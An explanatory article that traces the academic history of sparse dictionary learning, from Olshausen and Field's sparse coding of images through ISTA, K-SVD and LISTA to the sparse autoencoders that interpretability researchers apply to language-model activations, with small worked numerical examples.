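# Academic precedents for sparse dictionary learning of neural network features

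## Features, dictionaries and sparse codes

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for describing data as sums of a few reusable parts. The data are vectors (lists of numbers), which may represent patches of photographs, stretches of sound or the meanings of words. The methods learn a set of patterns, called a dictionary, so that a weighted sum of just a few patterns approximates each vector. In the 1990s, neuroscientists used the idea to model how the visual part of the brain represents images, while signal processing researchers worked on a closely related problem.

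Since 2022, interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have used sparse dictionary learning to break down the internal states of language models. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that computes a vector's weights on the dictionary entries in one pass and then rebuilds the vector from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes sparse autoencoders as "built directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning". How much the newer papers added to that work, and how well they acknowledged it, depends on the specific claim, and explaining the claims requires some vocabulary.

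### Inside a transformer

A neural network computes in layers. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector. A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The activation vector for "bank" differs from one sentence to the next because it includes information from the surrounding text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each token enters a transformer as an initial vector, its embedding, and every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

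A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately. The MLP multiplies the residual-stream vector h by a matrix W₁ and adds a constant vector b₁, which gives a longer list. It applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry of that list; one common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix W₂, with its own constant b₂, brings the list back to the width of the stream:

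MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The entries of the long middle list, σ(W₁h + b₁), are the MLP's neurons. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

"Activation vector" can therefore mean the residual stream, the middle list of neurons or the MLP's output, and researchers have run dictionary learning on all of these. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, the individual neuron is at least a natural candidate for a unit of meaning. The architecture doesn't single out the residual stream's coordinates in this way because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices around it to match without changing the model's behaviour.

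### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are often poor units of meaning too. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether the three share some subtle property, they generated images optimised to excite the neuron. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than one common feature. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can study one at a time.

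Language models have the same problem. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in another small language model.

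Researchers still dispute how far this disqualifies neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with eight billion parameters chose verbs that agreed with their subjects. They kept a chosen set of MLP neurons running and fixed all the others at their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference for the right verb almost completely, and circuits made from sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller. The result doesn't show whether each of the 200 neurons does unrelated jobs elsewhere. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, has proposed that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across patterns that are in fact related, according to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026).

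Olah and colleagues proposed that the basic units of a network are features rather than neurons, and that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, or a particular mixture of neurons. A feature in this sense is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean", that a network is thought to represent as a direction. Barez and colleagues list several known exceptions, in which no single direction captures how a network represents something. If the proposal holds for most features, a token's activation vector is a sum of several directions, since a token usually has several properties at once. Interpreting the vector then means recovering the terms of that sum. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions, so there are more candidate directions than dimensions.

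### The equation

Sparse dictionary learning states this problem in one line:

x = Dz + error

Here x is the data, a vector of n numbers, and D is the dictionary, an n × m matrix whose columns are called atoms. The vector z holds one weight for each atom, so Dz is the weighted sum of the atoms. The error is the difference between x and Dz. When nearly all the weights are zero, z is a sparse code for x. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the data have dimensions (m > n) and undercomplete if it has fewer. The words "atom" and "dictionary" come from signal processing, where *Blind Source Separation Based on Sparsity* (2025) credits them to a 1993 paper by Mallat and Zhang.

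Sparsity limits how many atoms each vector uses, but the dictionary can still be very large because different vectors use different atoms. Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms for a layer of 512 neurons. They call the columns of D feature directions and add a fixed offset to the sum, but the problem is otherwise the one above. Both they and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham and colleagues, identify it as the established problem of sparse dictionary learning.

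### Three atoms in a plane

A two-dimensional example shows what an overcomplete dictionary does. The dictionary has three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and the vector to represent is x = (1.2, 1.6).

With only the two axis atoms there is exactly one way to build x, namely 1.2 of the first plus 1.6 of the second. Adding (0.6, 0.8) changes that. Put any weight t on the new atom, and the axis atoms can make up the difference with weights 1.2 − 0.6t and 1.6 − 0.8t. Every value of t gives an exact solution, with no error at all. Four of them:

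| Weight on (1, 0) | Weight on (0, 1) | Weight on (0.6, 0.8) | Atoms in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.6 | −0.8 | 3 | 3 |

More generally, every vector has infinitely many exact codes whenever the atoms span the space and outnumber its dimensions, as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes for equations of this form. These codes are all equally accurate, so we use sparsity to choose between them. In this example, the sparsest code is the third row, where x is twice the atom (0.6, 0.8).

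One can prove that no other exact code for x is as sparse. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, is zero. In the example, any two atoms point in different directions and so are independent, but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. If two different codes both reproduce x exactly, D maps their difference to zero, so the numbers of atoms they use must add up to at least the spark. If one code uses fewer than half that number, any other must therefore use more than half. The single-atom code uses fewer than 3/2 atoms, so it is the unique sparsest.

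Beyond the theorem's limit, the sparsest code may not be unique. The vector (1, 2) lies along none of the three atoms, and it has three different two-atom codes: 1 and 2 on the axis atoms, −0.5 and 2.5 on (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), or 2/3 and 5/3 on (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Counting atoms does not distinguish them. A preference for few atoms recovers the right code only if the data were built from few atoms. The limit is much higher in higher dimensions. When every set of n atoms in n dimensions is linearly independent, the spark is n + 1, and *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) states that an exact code using up to n/2 atoms is then the unique sparsest one. For 512 neurons, that would allow up to 256 atoms at a time.

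Real activation vectors meet these conditions only approximately, so the equation includes an error term. Suppose x is (1.25, 1.55). The axis atoms still reproduce it exactly, while the atom (0.6, 0.8) alone, with weight 1.99, leaves an error of length 0.07. Which code is better depends on how much error one will accept to use one fewer atom, and every practical method has to set that trade-off.

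The example also starts with a known dictionary, whereas sparse dictionary learning has to find the atoms and the codes together. Repetition in the data would lead a method to the atom (0.6, 0.8). If the data contain (0.3, 0.4), (1.2, 1.6), (2.4, 3.2) and many more vectors along that line, a dictionary with this atom codes each of them with one weight instead of two. This reduces the number of weights needed across the whole collection, so atoms come to reflect whatever recurs in the data. The length of an atom is arbitrary, because (1.2, 1.6) with weight 1 gives the same vector as (0.6, 0.8) with weight 2. Bricken and colleagues therefore fix every direction at length 1. Even when the dictionary is known, finding the sparsest exact code is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large cases, and algorithms differ mainly in how they approximate it.

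### Credit and novelty

Discussions of precedent tend to conflate credit with novelty. A paper gives proper credit if it cites earlier work where that work bears on a claim and describes it correctly. A claim or result is novel if no one had already stated or shown it, regardless of what the paper cites.

An invented case shows that a paper can report a new result without crediting earlier work accurately, and vice versa. In 1990 Ito publishes a method for splitting a recording of an orchestra into its instruments. In 2000 Novak applies it to the noise of ship engines and detects worn bearings, which nobody had done before. He cites Ito but wrongly writes that her method needs a separate recording of each instrument. In 2005 Okafor repeats Novak's experiment on the same type of engine, and cites and describes both predecessors accurately. Her result is not new, though it may be useful as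 a replication. Bad credit can also make work look newer than it is. Novak's readers will think that he removed a limitation which never existed, unless they check Ito's paper.

A paper that trains a sparse autoencoder on a language model might be new in some respects and old in others, so the novelty of its algorithm needs to be judged separately from the novelty of its hypothesis about networks. The algorithm consists of an objective that rewards accuracy and sparsity, and a procedure for optimising it. If an earlier paper used the same objective and procedure, the algorithm is not new, even if the earlier data were photographs. The hypothesis is that a network's activation vectors are sparse sums of directions drawn from a set larger than the number of dimensions in the space. A paper can state this hypothesis without running any algorithm, or use the algorithm without assuming the hypothesis.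 Barez and colleagues caution that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where superposition is absent, so a successful run does not by itself establish the hypothesis.

The application means running dictionary learning on activation vectors from a neural network. Whether a precedent counts depends partly on how closely its vectors must resemble activations. A word embedding, for example, is a fixed vector for each word, learned from which words occur together. It resembles an activation vector but doesn't change from sentence to sentence. The demonstration is evidence that the atoms are interpretable, that they affect what the network does, and that both hold for more than a few hand-picked examples. Demonstrations vary in strength, so it matters what the earlier work measured and on what kind of model.

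Bricken and colleagues write of their equation that "this decomposition is not new", and they say their paper aims to provide a detailed demonstration. Pointing out that sparse coding is decades old therefore doesn't contradict what they say about the equation. An earlier demonstration of the same kind would be a stronger objection.

### The main works, 1996 to 2024

Barez and colleagues trace the idea to Barlow's 1961 work on the brain. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) begins its table of attempts to extract interpretable codes with Ritter and Kohonen's 1989 study of word statistics. The years below mostly follow those two surveys, and some of the works circulated earlier as preprints.

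- 1996: Olshausen and Field, sparse coding of natural images
- 1997: Olshausen and Field, sparse coding with an overcomplete dictionary
- 2000: Lewicki and Sejnowski, learning overcomplete representations
- 2006: Aharon and colleagues, the K-SVD algorithm for learning dictionaries
- 2011: Ng, lecture notes on the sparse autoencoder
- 2012: Murphy and colleagues, non-negative sparse embeddings of words
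- 2015: Faruqui and colleagues, sparse coding of existing word embeddings
- 2017: Subramanian and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings
- 2018: Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, sparse coding of word embeddings, with a theory of word senses
- 2019: Zhang and colleagues, dictionary learning on word vectors
- 2021: Yun and colleagues, dictionary learning on the layers of a transformer
- 2022: Elhage and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*
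- December 2022: Sharkey and colleagues, an interim report on sparse autoencoders and superposition
- September 2023: Cunningham and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*
- October 2023: Bricken and colleagues, *Towards Monosemanticity*
- 2024: Templeton and colleagues, sparse autoencoders on a large commercial language model
- 2024: Gao and colleagues, methods for scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders

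## Olshausen and Field's sparse coding of natural images

Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first region of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each responds to a particular pattern of light and dark, called its receptive field. Physiologists had found that these receptive fields are localised (each covers a small part of the scene), oriented (a cell might respond to an edge at 45 degrees but hardly at all to a vertical one) and bandpass (a cell responds to detail of a certain fineness, and less to anything much finer or coarser). In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (*Nature*, 1996), Olshausen and Field asked why the cells have these properties. Other researchers had trained learning algorithms on photographs to try to reproduce the properties, but none had obtained a full set of receptive fields with all three.

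Olshausen and Field tested whether these properties follow from an economical description of natural scenes, in which only a few units are active for any one image. Barlow (1961) had proposed a related idea 35 years earlier in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*. He suggested that relays in the sensory pathways recode messages to use fewer nerve impulses while losing little information. He pointed out that the sensory cortex has vastly more cells than incoming fibres, and that spreading the same information over more cells lowers the total number of impulses needed.

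Barlow then speculated that a handful of cells, perhaps only one, might represent everything a person experiences at one instant. He compared this with a writer who evokes a complex scene using four words a second from a vocabulary of about 10,000. With a vocabulary of a million cells and ten impulses a second in total, each cell would fire about once a day. He offered this "for entertainment only". In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he turned a milder version into one of five "dogmas", which held that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons.

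Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, applied the argument to photographs. He suggested that natural scenes are roughly sums of local patterns that have the same shape at different sizes, which would allow a sparse code. Olshausen and Field credit the sparseness proposal to this paper and to Field's 1987 paper. They also cite Barlow's 1989 paper, but not his 1961 one, for the related aim of a minimum-entropy code, whose units are as predictable as possible.

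### The objective and the two steps

Olshausen and Field treated a small patch of an image as a vector x of pixel values and approximated it by Dz. They called the atoms basis functions, and looked for the dictionary and the codes that minimise a cost:

E = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ S(zᵢ/σ)

The left-hand term is the squared error, summed over the pixels. The other term adds a penalty for each weight. λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy, and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of the penalty S(u), |u|, log(1 + u²) and −exp(−u²), and got similar results with all three.

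Each version gives a smaller penalty for putting all the activity on one atom than for spreading it across several. Take the vector (1.2, 1.6) and the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, with S(u) = |u| and σ = 1. The code that uses the two axis atoms has a total penalty of 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8, while the code that puts a weight of 2 on (0.6, 0.8) has a penalty of only 2. Both codes reconstruct the vector exactly, so the second is preferred for its smaller penalty.

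For their main experiment, Olshausen and Field used the penalty log(1 + u²). It shrinks small weights but, unlike |u|, generally doesn't push them to exactly zero, because it is flat there. Their codes were therefore sparse only in the sense that most weights were close to zero and a few were large.

The algorithm alternates between two steps, inferring the codes and updating the atoms. To infer the code of a patch, it holds the dictionary fixed and adjusts the weights until E stops falling. Olshausen and Field write the adjustment as a differential equation:

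dzᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ zⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(zᵢ/σ)

Here bᵢ, the dot product of atom i with the patch, measures how well the two match, and Cᵢⱼ, the dot product of atoms i and j, measures how much they overlap. The equation raises a weight when its atom matches the patch and lowers it when other active atoms already account for the match. The last term, where S′ is the slope of S, pulls the weight towards zero.

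In an overcomplete dictionary, the overlap term does the most to keep redundant atoms inactive. The dot products of (1.2, 1.6) with the three atoms are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so matching alone would activate all three. If S(u) = |u| and λ/σ = 0.1, the weight on (0.6, 0.8) settles at 1.9, slightly below 2 because of the penalty on the size of weights. After subtracting the overlap with that atom, (1, 0) has only 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.9 = 0.06 left and (0, 1) has 0.08. Neither exceeds the penalty's pull of 0.1, so both weights stay at zero. Olshausen and Field used conjugate gradients, a standard optimisation method, rather than simulating the equation for each patch, and stopped when E changed by less than 1%.

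To update the atoms, the algorithm holds the weights fixed and moves the dictionary a small step downhill on E, averaged over many patches:

change in D = η × average of (x − Dz)zᵀ

where η sets the step size. Each atom moves towards the part of the patches that the current sum fails to reproduce, in proportion to how strongly the patches used that atom. One more adjustment is necessary, because the length of an atom is arbitrary and the algorithm could lower the charge just by lengthening the atoms. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting each atom's length to keep the variance of its weights equal to that of the others.

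### What the atoms looked like

Olshausen and Field first ran the algorithm on artificial images built from known parts. Each image was a random combination of a few bright pixels, a few gratings (regular stripes), or a few Gabor functions (short striped patches that overlap one another). Starting from random atoms, the algorithm recovered the original parts in all three cases.

The real data came from ten photographs, 512 by 512 pixels, of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Coarse detail accounts for far more of the variance in such images than fine detail, so squared error would have favoured coarse detail. Olshausen and Field filtered the images to even out the variance and removed the very finest detail, which contains artefacts of the pixel grid. They then trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, updating the dictionary after every 100 patches. The dictionary stabilised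 after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

The vast majority of the atoms were small striped patterns, each at its own position, angle and scale. A few coarse ones covered most of the patch. To compare the atoms with physiology, Olshausen and Field measured the model's receptive fields much as an experimenter would measure a cell's, by presenting a single spot at every position and recording each weight's response. The receptive fields closely resembled the atoms.

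| | Learned receptive fields (mean) | Simple cells |
|---|---|---|
| Range of spatial frequencies | 1.1 octaves | about 1.5 octaves |
| Length divided by width | 1.3 | about 2 |

An octave is a doubling of frequency. The learned fields were somewhat stubbier and more narrowly tuned than real ones, and Olshausen and Field described the two as "reasonably similar". Both learned figures had a standard deviation of 0.5.

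They also compared the trained atoms with random ones at the same sparsity setting. Training lowered the entropy of the weights from 4.6 to 4.0 bits and raised their kurtosis, which is higher for distributions with a sharp peak and long tails, from 7 to 20. The squared error was 10% of the image variance. The weights on the random atoms already had positive kurtosis because the inference step makes any code sparser, so the comparison isolates the effect of training from that of the sparsity penalty.

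Olshausen and Field concluded that accuracy and sparsity together are sufficient to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells. They didn't claim that sparsity is necessary, and noted that several other learning algorithms might produce similar results. In *Development of localized oriented receptive fields by learning a translation-invariant code*, Rao and Ballard (1998) obtained such receptive fields from a code that handles shifts in an image's position. The match with simple cells therefore supports the sparse coding account of the visual cortex but doesn't rule out alternatives.

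### Why principal component analysis gives something else

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is a standard way to summarise data with a few directions. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Earlier researchers had used it to model simple cells. When Olshausen and Field ran it on 8 by 8 patches of natural scenes, nearly all of the 64 components extended across the whole patch, and the vast majority resembled no known receptive field.

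PCA can miss the directions that data lie along, partly because its components must be at right angles to each other. Suppose half of a set of two-dimensional data points lie along (1, 0) and the other half, equally spread out, lie along (0.6, 0.8). A sparse dictionary with those two atoms describes each point with one weight. PCA instead returns roughly (0.89, 0.45), which runs midway between the two lines, and (−0.45, 0.89). Neither direction lies along the data, so every point except zero needs both weights.

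PCA also uses only pairwise statistics, meaning how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. A featureless oval cloud of points with the same pairwise statistics as the two lines would give the same components. In another paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) argued that many important forms of structure in images can't be detected from pairwise statistics.

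Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up. In their letter to *Nature*, Olshausen and Field compared the principal components of natural scenes with those of images that had the same amplitudes but random phases. The components looked identical, even though the random-phase images were a kind of noise with no edges. Field had argued in 1994 that the structure that makes sparse coding of images possible lies in the phases, so PCA discards the information that a sparse code would use.

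PCA also can't produce an overcomplete dictionary, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. This limitation matters more for the later work on language models. As Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) pointed out, the related method of independent component analysis doesn't require right angles, but its usual form still allows no more atoms than dimensions.

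### What the 1997 paper added

Olshausen and Field had already pointed out in 1996 that their algorithm could learn overcomplete dictionaries. They explained that when atoms overlap, the sparsity penalty selects those most effective for representing the structure in the image. Whether their 192-atom dictionary was overcomplete depends on how one counts dimensions. It was undercomplete relative to the 256 pixels in a 16 by 16 patch. However, they defined overcompleteness by the number of "meaningful dimensions", and their filter strongly weakened the finest detail, above 200 cycles per picture. The waves below that cutoff make up a little under half of those that a 512-pixel image can hold. By this rough estimate, a patch had about 120 meaningful dimensions, and the dictionary was overcomplete by a factor of about 1.5.

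Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, described the method at greater length, focusing on the overcomplete case and what it would imply for real neurons. Their main conclusion was that the weights in an overcomplete sparse code depend nonlinearly on the input, because the algorithm uses only the atoms that a given input needs. A linear cell's response to two stimuli shown together is the sum of its responses to each alone, and the weights would behave this way if the atoms were independent of one another and the error were zero.

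The three atoms in the plane are an exaggerated example of this. The sparsest code for (1.2, 0) is a weight of 1.2 on (1, 0), and for (0, 1.6) it is a weight of 1.6 on (0, 1). Their sum is (1.2, 1.6), whose sparsest code is a weight of 2 on (0.6, 0.8) and zero on the others. Adding the second stimulus switches off the unit for the first and switches on a unit that responded to neither alone.

Physiologists had observed that simple cells respond almost linearly, with slight deviations. Olshausen and Field suggested that overcomplete sparse coding might explain these deviations, and proposed experiments to test their predictions. Overcompleteness also fits Barlow's remark that the cortex has many more cells than incoming fibres. The motive for overcompleteness in 1997 was biological, whereas the later motive was the superposition hypothesis.

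### From images to activations

Interpretability researchers kept most of the mathematics but changed what the symbols stand for. In Olshausen and Field's model, the data are natural images and each neuron corresponds to one dictionary atom. When Bricken and colleagues decomposed the neurons of a small language model in 2023, their data were the activations of those neurons.

| | Olshausen and Field | Bricken and colleagues |
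|---|---|---|
| Data vector x | Pixels of an image patch | Activations of a layer's neurons for one token |
| Atom | A pattern of light and dark | A direction across the neurons |
| Weight zᵢ | Activity of one model neuron | Strength of one feature |
| Main reason for sparsity | Images contain few structures at a time, and activity is costly | Each token has few of the possible features |
| Reason for overcompleteness | The cortex may have more neurons than the input has dimensions | The network may have more features than neurons |

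Olshausen and Field used sparse coding as a theory of what neurons do. Each of their model neurons stands for a single pattern, so one can find out what it represents by looking at its receptive field. Interpretability researchers turned to dictionary learning because many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. These researchers use sparse coding as a tool to separate those patterns.

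Barez and colleagues give the standard cost for a sparse autoencoder as the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. This is Olshausen and Field's cost with S(u) = |u|, one of the three versions they tried in 1996. Klindt and colleagues write out the same two alternating steps that Olshausen and Field used, with an activation vector in place of the image patch. The main algorithmic difference is that an autoencoder replaces the inference step with a single pass through an encoder, a change with its own history in the intervening years. Sparse autoencoders are also overcomplete, on a much larger scale.

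The 1996 and 1997 papers don't discuss explaining an artificial network, and Olshausen and Field left the later, highly nonlinear stages of vision as a challenge for future work. (Olshausen later co-wrote papers that applied dictionary learning to word vectors and to a transformer.) The two researchers could compare their atoms with receptive fields that physiologists had measured independently in animals. Nobody has a comparable list of a language model's true features, so interpretability researchers have to judge atoms by whether people can make sense of them and by how changing them affects the model's output.

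Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe Olshausen and Field's result as a discovery of superposition in visual data under a different name. That is fair if superposition means only that the data are sums of a few parts from a large set. Olshausen and Field wrote of images as a "linear superposition" of basis functions. But the superposition hypothesis is about trained networks, and a finding about photographs can't establish it.

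Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with the weights replaced by random numbers. They then had a language model describe what each atom responds to, and tested how well the descriptions predicted the atom's activity. The scores for trained and random models were similar, and far closer to each other than to those of a control that received fresh noise in place of each token. Readable atoms from a network with random weights can't reflect anything the network learned.

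One possible explanation is that the sparse structure was already in the text, as it was in Olshausen and Field's photographs. If x = Dz, where z is sparse, then Wx = (WD)z for any matrix W, so Wx has the same sparse code with different atoms. A layer can therefore pass on the sparse structure of its input whatever its weights are. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, and Heap and colleagues left open whether random networks preserve such structure or add to it. They did find that atoms from later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens in trained models, while in random models they continued to respond to one token or a few.

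## How sparse coding became the sparse autoencoder

Olshausen and Field's algorithm finds the code of each image patch by iterative optimisation, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes a code with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Researchers moved from the first method to the second in stages, and by 2013 they had published all the main parts of the autoencoders that interpretability researchers began training on language models, at a new scale, in 2022.

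Sparse coding alternates between inference and updating the dictionary. Inference has to be repeated for every vector, so most attempts to save time focused on that step.

### Matching pursuit and the L1 penalty

Mallat and Zhang's matching pursuit (1993) does inference greedily, with a dictionary chosen in advance. It takes the dot product of the vector with every atom, picks the atom whose dot product has the largest absolute value, and uses that dot product as the atom's weight. It then subtracts the weighted atom and repeats the procedure on the remainder until it has used a set number of atoms or the remainder is small enough.

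In the three-atom example, with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), matching pursuit codes the vector (1.2, 1.6) exactly in one step, using (0.6, 0.8) with weight 2. It does worse on (1, 2). It again picks (0.6, 0.8) first, with weight 2.2, and then corrects the error with weights of −0.32 on (1, 0) and 0.24 on (0, 1). It uses all three atoms for a vector that any two of them could build.

The main alternative is to penalise the sum of the absolute weights (the L1 penalty). Olshausen and Field tried it in 1996, and Tibshirani proposed it for statistical regression the same year as the LASSO. When the atoms are fixed, the penalised cost has no misleading local minima, so a procedure that keeps moving downhill ends at a best code. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) name two standard procedures: the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which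 they credit to Daubechies and colleagues (2004), and FISTA, Beck and Teboulle's faster version from 2009.

### One step of ISTA is a ReLU encoder

The weights in a sparse autoencoder are usually never negative, so the relevant version of ISTA has the same restriction. It minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ, with every zᵢ ≥ 0

by repeating a single update with step size η:

z ← ReLU(z + η(Dᵀ(x − Dz) − λ))

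Much as in Olshausen and Field's equation, a weight rises if the dot product of its atom with the unexplained part of the vector, x − Dz, is greater than λ, and falls if it is smaller. ReLU keeps the weight from falling below zero.

If the code starts at all zeros, Dz vanishes from the first update, which becomes

z = η ReLU(Dᵀx − λ)

The factor η only rescales the code. The rest of the step is an ordinary neural network layer with a bias of −λ for every atom. Its weights are the atoms, an arrangement known as tied weights. An autoencoder with tied weights therefore performs only the first step of ISTA. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) likewise treats a run of ISTA as the forward pass of a deep network, and the sparse autoencoder as a one-layer network trained on the LASSO objective.

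Stopping there causes errors, because the first step doesn't account for overlap between atoms. For the earlier example x = (1.2, 1.6), with λ = 0.5, the one-pass encoder subtracts 0.5 from the dot products 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 and returns (0.7, 1.1, 1.5). Only the third atom belongs in the sparsest code, so the other two activations are false. The atoms weighted by these activations sum to (1.6, 2.3), which is 40% longer than x.

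Full inference returns (0, 0, 1.5). The third atom leaves only 0.3 and 0.4 unexplained along the other two, below the λ of 0.5, so they stay at zero, as they did with the smaller penalty in the earlier calculation.

ISTA takes a while to get there. The usual step size is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which is 2 for this dictionary, so η = 0.5:

| | Weight on (1, 0) | Weight on (0, 1) | Weight on (0.6, 0.8) |
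|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Step 2 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Step 6 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Step 12 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.30 |
| Step 16 | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |

The weights after step 1 are half those of the one-pass encoder because of the factor η. The third atom then gradually accounts for more of x, and the false activations disappear one by one.

A one-pass encoder with tied weights can also remove the false activations, but only with a stronger bias. A bias of −1.7 is enough, since the larger false dot product is 1.6. That bias leaves the third atom with a weight of only 0.3, compared with 2 in the sparsest exact code.

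### K-SVD

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published K-SVD in 2006. It keeps a greedy inference step, with a limit on the number of atoms per vector, but changes the dictionary update. Olshausen and Field moved all the atoms a small distance at each step, whereas K-SVD updates them one at a time. For each atom, it collects the vectors that use the atom and subtracts the contributions of the other atoms. It then replaces the atom with the direction that best fits the remainder, and resets the atom's weights to match. It finds this direction with a standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, which gives the method its name.

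Aharon and colleagues also recommended replacing atoms that hardly any vector uses with the data vectors that the dictionary represents worst. Bricken and colleagues used a similar method, called resampling, in 2023. They periodically looked for autoencoder units that had stopped responding to anything, and reset those units' encoder weights to match data points that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

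### Encoders that learn to predict the code

Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, added a linear encoder that predicts the code. Their method still searched for each code, looking for one that both reconstructed the input and stayed close to the encoder's prediction. The method then adjusted the encoder and the atoms together, so the encoder learned to predict the result of the search.

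Lee, Ng and two co-authors kept full inference in *Efficient Sparse Coding Algorithms*, also from 2006, which used an L1 penalty and offered faster solvers for inference and for the dictionary update. By 2011, Ng's lecture notes on the sparse autoencoder had dropped the search for each input's code. They describe an ordinary autoencoder with an extra penalty that pushes each hidden unit's average activity over the data towards a small target. This penalty controls how often a unit is active, whereas an L1 penalty acts on the code of each individual input.

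Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, started from ISTA itself. In its non-negative form, one can rewrite the update as

z ← ReLU(Wx + Sz − θ)

where W = ηDᵀ, S = I − ηDᵀD (I is the identity matrix) and θ = ηλ. The matrix S contains the overlaps between atoms. Gregor and LeCun fixed the number of updates in advance and learned W, S and θ from examples, by training the network to reproduce the codes that a full optimisation had found. Their method, learned ISTA or LISTA, takes the dictionary as given.

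If LISTA starts from zero and stops after one update, S has no effect and the output is ReLU(Wx − θ). The learned W no longer has to match the atoms. Bricken and colleagues' encoder has this form, except that it also subtracts a learned offset from x. They trained it together with the atoms instead of training it to reproduce codes computed beforehand.

Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) also computes the code in one pass, with tied weights, but keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active atoms directly, with no L1 penalty to shrink their activations. Gao and colleagues scaled up the same rule, TopK, in 2024. Tang, Saini and colleagues credit the rule to Makhzani and Frey in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

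| Method | How it finds a code | How it learns the atoms | Source of sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit, 1993 | Greedy selection | Takes them as given | Limit on atoms or error |
| Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Repeated optimisation | Small gradient steps | Penalty on each code |
| K-SVD, 2006 | Greedy selection | One atom at a time | Limit on atoms |
| Ranzato and colleagues, 2006 | Search near an encoder's guess | Gradient steps, with the encoder | Sparsifying nonlinearity |
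| LISTA, 2010 | A few learned steps | Takes them as given | Learned thresholds |
| Ng's notes, 2011 | One pass | Gradient steps, with the encoder | Penalty on average activity |
| k-sparse autoencoder, 2013 | One pass, tied weights | Gradient steps, with the encoder | Keeps the k largest |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One pass, separate weights | Gradient steps, with the encoder | ReLU and L1 penalty |

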